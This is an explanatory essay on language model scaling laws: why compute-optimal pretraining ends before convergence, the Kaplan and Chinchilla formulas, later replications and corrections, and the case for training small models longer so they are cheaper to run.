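# Why language model pretraining stops short of convergence

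## Pretraining, prediction loss and four meanings of convergence

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the predictor into something like an assistant.

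Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best use of a fixed amount of computing is to train a very large model and stop well before its prediction error has stopped falling, a finding they headed "Convergence is inefficient". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, rejected much of that paper's advice about model size but kept this conclusion. So the strongest model a developer can train with a given amount of computing is normally one that more pretraining would still improve. Whether stopping there is wasteful depends on what "converged" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

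### What training minimises

Training reduces the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose a text runs "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at", and the model gave "degrees" a probability of 0.9, "Celsius" 0.5 and the final "at" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, and their average is 1.03 nats per token. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Guessing uniformly over the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

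For a passage of T + 1 tokens the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

averaged over many passages. The algorithm takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it, works out in which direction each parameter should move to reduce that loss, moves them all slightly and goes on to the next batch. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice, read 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of 1.5 million and later 3 million. That comes to some 600,000 or 700,000 adjustments in all.

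A pass, or epoch, is one run through the whole training text. When Bengio wrote *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (2012), full training on a finite data set usually took many epochs. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes a single epoch as standard for recent language models. This is approximate, because a model's training text can mix sources that are used at different rates. Chinchilla's training covered the Wikipedia part of its text 3.4 times, the main web collection 1.24 times and only 13 per cent of the available GitHub code.

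The cost of all this has a simple estimate. Running the model forward on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the adjustments takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens read, the training compute is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

floating-point operations. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, such as part of the work of relating tokens to one another within a passage. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the simple figure.

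The formula can give similar compute for models trained on very different amounts of text per parameter. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 8.03 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) converts to 7.2 × 10²³ operations and about 1,870 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, used 5.9 × 10²³ operations at 20 tokens per parameter. Llama's compute budget was about a fifth larger, but its ratio of tokens to parameters was more than ninety times higher.

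### The floor and the three terms

No predictor can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If half of all passages that begin "The coin landed on" continue with "heads" and half with "tails", the best possible forecast gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats every time. A model that gives heads 0.8 and tails 0.2 has an average loss of 0.916 nats, which training can reduce by at most 0.223.

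As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, expected loss equals the entropy of the next token plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This holds exactly for any model and any text. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated the two parts from fitted curves and called them the irreducible loss and the reducible loss, respectively. The entropy depends on the kind of text, how the tokeniser splits it, and how much of the preceding text the predictor can use. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, note that it falls as the context grows longer.

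Hoffmann and colleagues divided the reducible part once more. From over 400 training runs (the next section takes up the fitting) they arrived at what people now call the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They read E as the loss of an ideal process for generating the text, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The size term, A/N^α, is there because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters does worse than that ideal. About the data term, B/D^β, they are blunt: it captures the fact that "the transformer is not trained to convergence", since it takes a finite number of steps on a sample of the text. (The transformer is the network design that these models share.)

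Their appendix makes this interpretation precise by comparing three predictors: the best of all possible functions, the best transformer of size N, and the transformer that one pass over D tokens produces. The size term is the loss of the best transformer of that size minus the loss of the best function. The data term is the loss of the trained transformer minus the loss of the best one of its size. The data term combines two shortfalls, because D tokens are only a sample of the text that exists and because a single pass does not find the best fit even to that sample. The formula does not separate them, so it cannot show whether a second pass over the same text would lower the loss.

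Because the exponents are small, halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens, and halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters. Neither term reaches zero at any finite scale. If the formula is right, every pretraining run so far has stopped short of convergence, and developers choose only how far short. This is uncertain because the formula was fitted to runs of at most about 500 billion tokens, and its behaviour at infinity is an extrapolation.

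### Four things "converged" can mean

In the weakest and most casual sense, a run has converged when its loss curve has stopped falling. *Osprey* (2026) reports on a two-layer network meant to draft text for a larger model to check. The network's perplexity on held-out text (text kept out of training) fell from about 520 to about 37 by step 10,000, then stayed roughly level until the run ended at step 55,000. A perplexity of 37 is a loss of 3.6 nats, nearly two nats above the E of Hoffmann and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the texts and tokenisers differ, but the difference in tokenisers is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The network had probably come near the limit of what two layers can do.

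A loss curve can also look flat while much improvement remains possible. Under the Chinchilla formula, every doubling of the text reduces the data term by about 18 per cent, but going from one trillion tokens to two takes a thousand times as much text as going from one billion to two. A plot of loss against tokens on linear axes therefore has a long, nearly level tail. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tracks an open model through 4.19 trillion tokens of general pretraining. The final 1.7 trillion still added 2.58 points on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, and 1.97 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. These are benchmark scores and not losses, so they are indirect evidence, but they suggest that the developers moved on to the next stage of training while general pretraining was still improving the model.

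In a stricter sense, a model has converged when it reaches its size limit, the loss that a model of its size would have after unlimited training on unlimited fresh text. In the Chinchilla formula, this limit is E + A/N^α. Kaplan and colleagues mostly mean this by convergence. They calculated that compute-efficient training stops about 10 per cent above the limit, compared with the 2 per cent they took as typical of researchers' practice. Stopping earlier can make better use of compute because a larger model has a lower size limit. For the same compute, a large model that stops well above its limit can still beat a small one that has nearly reached its own.

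Convergence can also mean reaching the lowest loss obtainable from a fixed body of text when everything else can vary, including model size, the number of passes over the text and the length of training. Estimates of this limit depend on the training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) used 200 million tokens and set no limit on compute. The standard recipe, with the number of passes and the model size tuned, reached a loss of 3.75 nats. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimate to 3.17. Any figure for the best loss from a text therefore reflects the methods found so far, and a better method may lower it.

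In the last sense, the only one that amounts to perfect prediction, the model has reached the irreducible loss. The divergence is zero, and the model gives every next token its true conditional probability. Cagnetta and colleagues state that this requires infinite data and a model class with enough capacity. To treat their fitted constant as an entropy, Henighan and colleagues similarly had to assume that an infinitely large transformer with infinite data could match the text's distribution exactly. On photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, they found that models with a billion parameters got within a few nats per image of the estimated floor. For language they could not meaningfully estimate the floor, and Kaplan and colleagues saw "no sign that our models are approaching it". Kim and colleagues later extrapolated their three recipes to infinite data and got floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats,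 though from experiments on no more than 1.6 billion tokens.

In practice, a model can converge in one of these senses but not another. A model that has reached the limit of its size cannot improve with more training, but it may still give thousands of tokens the wrong probability. Later sections test arguments that assume a perfect predictor. Those arguments require convergence in the last sense, which a flat loss curve does not show.

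### Fresh text, overfitting and overtraining

When a model trains on text it has not read before, the algorithm computes the loss on each batch before adjusting the parameters to it, so every batch is also a small test on unseen text. Bengio shows mathematically that if examples are drawn independently from one source and never repeat, the gradient from each example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the error on new examples. Training then works directly to reduce error on text outside the training set.

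Hoffmann and colleagues also use smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss, because their runs used fewer tokens than the corpus contained. This is nearly true for their mixture. At 500 billion tokens, the top of their range, only the Wikipedia text, 1 per cent of the mixture, would have been repeated. Duplicate documents would weaken the claim further, as would any ordering of the text that makes neighbouring batches similar.

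When text is reused, training loss falls below test loss because it partly measures how well the model fits passages it has already trained on. This gap alone doesn't mean the model does worse on new text. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compared a network trained for 100 passes over 50,000 examples with one trained once on 5 million different examples. Their test errors were similar, even though the first network had a large gap between training and test error. Kaplan and colleagues found much the same in language models with 300 million parameters. When training text was limited, test loss followed the curve for unlimited text for a while and then diverged from it, and the gap between training and test loss greatly overestimated how much the limited text had hurt performance.

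A model is overfitted when it has adapted to its training text so closely that its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues produced this by training a 300-million-parameter model too many times on the same 200 million tokens. An overtrained model has instead been trained on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size, so a larger model trained on less text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses "overtrained" in this sense for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

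By that standard Llama-3.1-8B is heavily overtrained, but the term doesn't imply that its last trillion tokens made it worse at predicting new text. The overfitted model of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had less than one distinct training token per parameter, about a thirtieth of Chinchilla's ratio.

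## Dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and text

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text, a small model on a lot of text, or something in between. Doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. The division that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. Kaplan and colleagues worked out this division in 2020, and their derivation shows why the best run ends before the model has converged.

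### Why an efficient run stops early

They fitted the loss of a model with N parameters, after S adjustment steps on plentiful text, as the sum of two parts:

$$L(N,S)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077}+\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

N_c and S_c are constants from the fit. The left-hand part is the loss the model would reach if training went on for ever, and the right-hand part is what further steps could still remove. Suppose the batch size stays fixed, so that compute is proportional to N times S. A model 1 per cent larger then gets about 1 per cent fewer steps. The left-hand part shrinks by 0.077 per cent of itself, and the right-hand part grows by 0.76 per cent of itself. At the best size the two changes cancel:

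$$0.077\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077}=0.76\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

The right-hand part is therefore 0.077/0.76 of the left-hand part, and an efficient run ends about 10 per cent above the model's converged loss. The budget has dropped out of the condition, which is why Kaplan and colleagues expected the same percentage at every scale. (In their full version the best batch size depends on the loss. That changes nothing here, because at the minimum a small change in model size leaves the loss where it was.)

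The 10 per cent comes from the gap between the two exponents. The right-hand part falls quickly with extra steps, while the left-hand part falls very slowly with extra parameters. Training therefore removes most of the loss that extra steps can remove early in the run, and after that, compute reduces the loss more if it goes into a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues compared a run that stops about 10 per cent above its converged loss with one that continues to within 2 per cent. To reach the same loss, the run that stops earlier uses a model 2.7 times as large, takes 7.7 times fewer steps and uses 65 per cent less compute.

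They also estimated how the best division changes as budgets grow. The best model size rose with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, so ten times the compute was best spent on a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. Developers took this seriously. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the next two years, including GPT-3, all trained on between 168 and 300 billion tokens, or 0.5 to 1.7 tokens per parameter.

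One weakness of the 2020 analysis, which it partly acknowledged, is that its formula has no irreducible loss. The 10 per cent is therefore a percentage of the whole loss, entropy included. The analysis acknowledged that the trend had to flatten somewhere, and its own laws eventually contradicted each other. Efficient training would use text that grew with compute roughly as C^0.26, but controlling overfitting needed text that grew as C^0.54, so the efficient amount of text would eventually be too small. The analysis estimated that this would happen at around 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, Chinchilla was trained with 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

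### Three estimates and a test

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, repeated the work with models of up to 16 billion parameters and changed the procedure in a way they thought decisive. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, at a pace that depends on the planned length of the training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same planned length for all their models and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size with several planned lengths. In their tests, the final loss was clearly worse when the planned length exceeded the actual length by more than 25 per cent.

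They then estimated the best division in three ways. First, they used the training curves to find the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute. Second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, trained models of many sizes with each, and plotted final loss against size. For every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. Third, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to all the final losses and calculated where its minimum lay.

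Under the three methods, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, and the amount of text as C^0.50, C^0.51 and C^0.54. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model roughly three times as large and about three times as much text. On two other collections, the parabola method gave model-size exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code.

When model size and the amount of text grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. By the first method, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens and one with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion, which is where the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the third method gave 4.1 trillion tokens, or over 60 per parameter, while the first gave 1.5 trillion.

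Hoffmann and colleagues ran a small test and a large one. The small test used 10²¹ operations, for which the 2020 rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and their first method gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size and peak learning rate, and the smaller model ended with the lower loss.

The large test compared two DeepMind models trained with the same compute budget. Gopher, the earlier model, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0. Its loss was also lower on all nineteen parts of The Pile, a public collection of text, by between about 3 and 16 per cent.

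Several things weaken the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla was trained with a better optimiser and a more precise copy of its parameters, and in a trial with 680-million-parameter models those changes alone gave a clear improvement. It was also trained on four times as much text, so that text was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on MMLU than on The Pile. Finally, they had only these two runs at that scale. The small test had fewer differences between its models, and it also favoured the smaller model trained on more text.

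### The data term's share of the loss

A ratio of 20 to 1 does not show how much of the loss more text could still remove. For that one needs the formula. Write K for C/6, so that ND = K and the text is D = K/N. The loss then depends on model size alone:

$$L(N)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,N^{\beta}}{K^{\beta}}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

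$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This is the same kind of balance as in the 2020 derivation. If the model grows by 1 per cent at the expense of the text, the size term falls by α per cent of itself and the data term rises by β per cent of itself, and at the optimum neither change outweighs the other. The reducible loss is the sum of the two terms, so the data term's share of it is

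$$\frac{B/D^{\beta}}{A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The two exponents are nearly equal, so the share is about half. It does not depend on C, A, B or E. A developer with a thousand times the budget trains a much better model, but if the division is compute-optimal, finite training still accounts for about half of the remaining reducible loss.

A larger budget shrinks both terms. At the optimum, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where the exponent is about −0.18 with the best current values of α and β. Ten times the compute removes about a third of each term, and halving them takes nearly fifty times the compute.

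In 2020 the two exponents were 0.077 and 0.76, and the part of the loss due to unfinished training was small. In the Chinchilla formula they are 0.34 and 0.28, and that part is as large as the part due to model size. Much of the difference comes from how the formulas treat the entropy of the text, which makes up most of a good model's loss. Kaplan and colleagues' left-hand term included this entropy as well as the loss from the model's shortcomings. The Chinchilla formula puts the entropy in a separate term, E, which leaves a much smaller term for model size, so the part due to unfinished training is larger relative to it.

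### The corrected formula, applied to Chinchilla

The published constants are not good enough for this calculation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked them by recovering the original data from a vector graphic. Each training run was a dot whose position gave model size and compute and whose colour gave the loss. They extracted 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01, and set aside five outliers with very little text per parameter. The published formula fitted the rest badly.

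Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. First, Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the fitted value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Second, they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting algorithm stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The second mistake also explains why they reported an implausibly narrow interval for the third method's size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have needed some 600,000 training runs.

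"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" fits the same formula to the recovered data and gets different values for all five constants. E is 1.8172, the size term has A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478, and the data term has B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

With these values, the third method agrees with the other two. For Chinchilla's budget, the optimum is about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind trained. At that optimum, the data term makes up an estimated 0.3478/0.7136, or 49 per cent, of the reducible loss. Halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as many tokens, rather than the 12 times implied by the published exponent.

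For the two DeepMind models the formula gives the following. The fourth decimal is there only so that the sums can be checked.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size term (nats) | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Data term (nats) | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Size limit, E plus size term | 1.8675 | 1.8987 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |
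| Loss above size limit | 7.1% | 4.0% |

Chinchilla's final loss was about 4 per cent above the limit set by its size. The published, rounded constants would put it 9 per cent above, because they make the data term more than twice as large. The 4 per cent gap is 48 per cent of Chinchilla's reducible loss, the amount by which its loss exceeded the irreducible loss, E. The exact percentages depend on E, which is hard to estimate.

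The formula predicts that with unlimited text, Gopher would reach a loss 0.03 nats lower than Chinchilla's. Gopher finished with a higher loss because it was trained on too little text, and 72 per cent of its reducible loss came from the data term. The predicted gap between the two models is only 1.3 per cent of the loss, while the measured gaps on The Pile start at about 3 per cent, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably came from its better optimiser and the other changes. Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter is also near the edge of the range the formula describes well.

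DeepMind could have lowered the loss of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by training it on more text, but not below 1.8987. By the same formula, a compute-optimal model trained with about 40 times Chinchilla's compute (some 480 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens) would match that limit, and any larger budget would take the loss lower. This extrapolates well beyond the runs behind the fit, but it gives a rough estimate of how inefficient it is to train to convergence.

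Under the corrected formula, the gap between a compute-optimal run's final loss and its size limit shrinks as budgets grow, because the reducible loss falls while the entropy stays constant. The gap is about 12 per cent for a run of 10²¹ operations, roughly what a full-length run of Kaplan and colleagues' largest model used, so their fixed 10 per cent was a reasonable description of the models they could train. It is 4 per cent at Chinchilla's budget and would be 2 per cent at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the budget of Meta's Llama 3 405B.

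### Why the two studies disagreed

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups fitted similar curves to similar networks, but Kaplan's group found that model size should grow with compute as C^0.73, while Hoffmann's found C^0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedules. A schedule poorly matched to the length of training does raise the loss, but two later studies found that it hardly affects the best division of compute between model size and text.

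Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the experiment one piece at a time, with over 900 training runs in all. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.88 in their raw results and arrived at 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, so the reproduction starts from the higher number. The results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, were as follows.

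| Experiment, each with the previous changes kept unless noted | Size exponent | Best tokens per parameter, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 set-up reproduced | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, decay removed | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

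The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates. In the reproduction, this omission understates compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Small models therefore appeared to need much less compute than they did, which distorted the trend from small to large models.

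Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A small model on a small budget should finish training before then, but it needed extra text to complete the warm-up. This made the best amount of text look too high for small budgets, so it appeared to grow too slowly as budgets increased. The final correction is for batch size, which was so large that small models got only a few hundred steps.

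Matching the learning rate decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this change essential. The last experiment used no decay and still gave an exponent of 0.50. Decay is worth using because it lowered the loss, and did so more at larger budgets. Porian and colleagues used models with at most 901 million parameters, but extending their final trend to Chinchilla's budget gives a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

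A second explanation, which took almost no training to test, is that Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters when they counted model size. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. They are a negligible fraction of a big model's parameters, but about half the total in a model with around 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the size range of the 2020 study, and counted parameters in the 2020 way. The size exponent came out at 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the published ones. Counting this way at these sizes would therefore have produced something close to the 2020 result even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly true.

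Experiments with five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters confirmed that the exponent relating the best model size to the compute budget depends on which parameters are counted. Counting all of them gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74 from the same runs.

Both investigations list the miscounting first, but they differ in how much of the discrepancy they attribute to other causes. Pearce and Song explain nearly all of it by counting alone, partly because they were trying to account for an exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues started from the raw exponent of 0.88 and had to correct the warm-up and the tuning as well. They also trained at a scale about a thousand times larger, so their list of causes is probably more complete. The remaining difference hardly matters for choosing a model size today, because the errors shrink as models grow, and both investigations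 find that model size and text should scale near-equally once the errors are corrected.

### How firm is 20 to 1?

The ratio of tokens to parameters is much less certain than the data term's share. The share depends only on the two exponents. It is 55 per cent with the published constants, 49 per cent with the corrected ones, and 43 per cent with the five outlier runs put back. The ratio also depends on A and B, and B is very poorly determined, with a corrected value of 2,085 and a standard error of 1,293. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that the recovered data are consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

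Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked the other input, the parameter counts. For all fifty models in the original list, the reported count differs from the number a standard formula gives for the model's dimensions, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. They refitted the Chinchilla formula with three different versions of the counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed around 20 each time.

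Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by a constant raised or lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters but kept it the same across compute budgets. Adding a constant to every count made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Omitting the embeddings is roughly an error of this second kind, because embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models, so the result fits with what Pearce and Song found. However, they trained no new models, so while they show that the 2022 runs do support a ratio of about 20, the best ratio for other texts and network designs remains open.

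The evidence is mixed on whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on text quality and model design. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which better text favoured fewer tokens per parameter. Hu and colleagues (2024) found that their models did best with more tokens per parameter, and credited improvements in model design since Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues doubt that explanation, because their own set-up included most of the same improvements and still reproduced the Chinchilla result. Twenty tokens per parameter is a sensible starting point for ordinary web text, but a developer about to spend a large budget would benefit from measuring the ratio again.

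Researchers disagree about how to measure the best split. Most developers, including Meta for Llama 3, fit a parabola to the curve of loss against the logarithm of model size at a fixed budget, and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives slightly wrong answers even on perfect data. Unless the exponents α and β are equal, the real curve is steeper on one side, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off the real minimum. With the rounded Chinchilla exponents, the error is about 4 per cent when the models range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, and 0.3 per cent when they range from half to twice the best size.

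The error can be much larger in real experiments, because the models that a developer trains may not be centred on the minimum. Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's data from a published figure and compared the parabolas with a direct fit of the whole formula. At the budget of Llama 3 405B, the parabolas put the optimal amount of text about 60 per cent higher than the direct fit did. When they removed the off-centre and nearly flat curves, the two methods agreed. The direct fit, their benchmark, could also be off, but this agreement suggests that the error came from the parabolas.

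Czech and colleagues estimate that a 60 per cent error in the amount of text wastes 6.5 per cent of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The waste is small because loss changes little near the best split between model size and text. Kaplan and colleagues had also noticed this. By their formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. Using 60 per cent more text and a correspondingly smaller model would not bring the model close to convergence either. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the data term's share of the reducible loss would fall from 49 to about 40 per cent.

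Because loss rises only slightly near the compute-optimal split, developers can also depart from it on purpose. Czech and colleagues observe that developers of small and medium-sized models usually do, training on more than the compute-optimal amount of text to get a model that is cheaper to run. They add that developers still often train their largest models near the optimum, and the half-share applies most directly to those models.

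## Training a small model longer to make it cheap to run

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of training compute, but running the model also takes compute. Processing a prompt and generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for every token, compared with six in training. If a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters handled ten trillion tokens over its lifetime, that would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

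### Minimising training and use together

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the compute-optimal problem round. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it at the lowest total cost, training and use together. If S is the number of tokens the model will serve, prompts and answers combined, the problem is

$$\min_{N,D}\; 6ND+2NS \quad\text{subject to}\quad E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}=\ell$$

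where ℓ is the target loss. A smaller model makes every served token cheaper, and the developer makes up for its lower capacity with more training text. The developer pays for that text once, while the saving grows with use.

Suppose the developer makes the model 1 per cent smaller. The size term rises by α per cent of itself, and the text has to grow until the data term has fallen by the same amount. At the cheapest size, what the smaller model saves is exactly what the extra text costs, which gives

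$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1+\frac{S}{3D}\right)$$

When S = 0, this is the compute-optimal balance between the two terms. Any use makes the bracket larger than 1, so the model that needs the least total compute has a larger size term and a smaller data term. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the data term's share of the reducible loss falls from 49 per cent for a model that is never used to 32 per cent for one that serves three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

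Sardana and colleagues prove that the equations have no general closed-form solution, so one must solve them numerically. The example here uses a target loss of 2.022 nats, which the corrected formula predicts for a model with the size and training token count of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives three ways to reach that loss and then serve ten trillion tokens, with compute in units of 10²³ operations.

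| Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.65 trillion | 1.3 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| 13.5 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

The 34-billion-parameter model needs the least training compute to reach this loss, but the 13.5-billion model has the lowest total compute for training and serving. The 8-billion model needs 5.5 times the training compute of the 34-billion model. Its total matches the 34-billion model's after about 11 trillion served tokens, but would be the lowest of any model size only at around 190 trillion.

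Each further cut in size needs more text than the last. Below about 5 billion parameters, no amount is enough, because the size term alone would exceed the reducible loss that the target allows. By the corrected formula, this critical size is roughly 15 per cent of the compute-optimal size, whatever the target. Sardana and colleagues cite De Vries (2023) for a higher figure, about 30 per cent, and found no evidence for it, because none of their models stopped improving. But a model approaches the lowest loss its size allows so gradually that a still-falling loss curve cannot rule out a limit slightly below the current loss.

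Counting operations also understates the case for small models, because an operation costs more when running a trained model than when training it. Chips typically reach 40 to 60 per cent of their peak speed during training, but can drop to as little as 1 per cent when generating an answer one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50 per cent for training and for reading prompts, 1 per cent for generation, 2023 rental prices, and requests averaging 70 prompt tokens and 215 generated ones. On those assumptions, an operation costs more than ten times as much in use as in training.

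Minimising money instead of operations favours a much smaller model trained on more tokens. In one example, the model must match a compute-optimal one with 30 billion parameters and serve five trillion tokens. The split that minimises operations is 16.4 billion parameters and 3.27 trillion training tokens, which saves 16 per cent. The cheapest split is 8.58 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, which saves 58 per cent and is close to what Meta chose for Llama-3.1-8B. At the same prices, and with the corrected constants, Llama's split would be the cheapest at roughly 15 trillion served tokens instead of 190 trillion.

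Sardana and colleagues calculated their savings with the original Chinchilla constants, so the exact percentages would change with the corrected ones. They also assume that developers can forecast demand before training and that demand does not depend on model size, though they concede that a smaller model may attract more use because it answers faster. The dollar figures depend most on the assumption that hardware utilisation is 1 per cent during generation, which is at the low end of the range they report.

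### What the small model gives up

The equal-loss comparison leaves out what else a developer could have trained with the same compute. The 7.2 × 10²³ operations used to train Llama-3.1-8B could instead train a 77-billion-parameter model on 1.55 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter and very near the optimum. The corrected formula gives the following:

| | 8 billion parameters | 77 billion parameters |
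|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 1.55 trillion |
| Size term (nats) | 0.173 | 0.079 |
| Data term (nats) | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| Reducible loss (nats) | 0.205 | 0.151 |
| Size limit (nats) | 1.990 | 1.896 |
| Predicted loss (nats) | 2.022 | 1.968 |
| Loss above size limit | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Operations to serve 10 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

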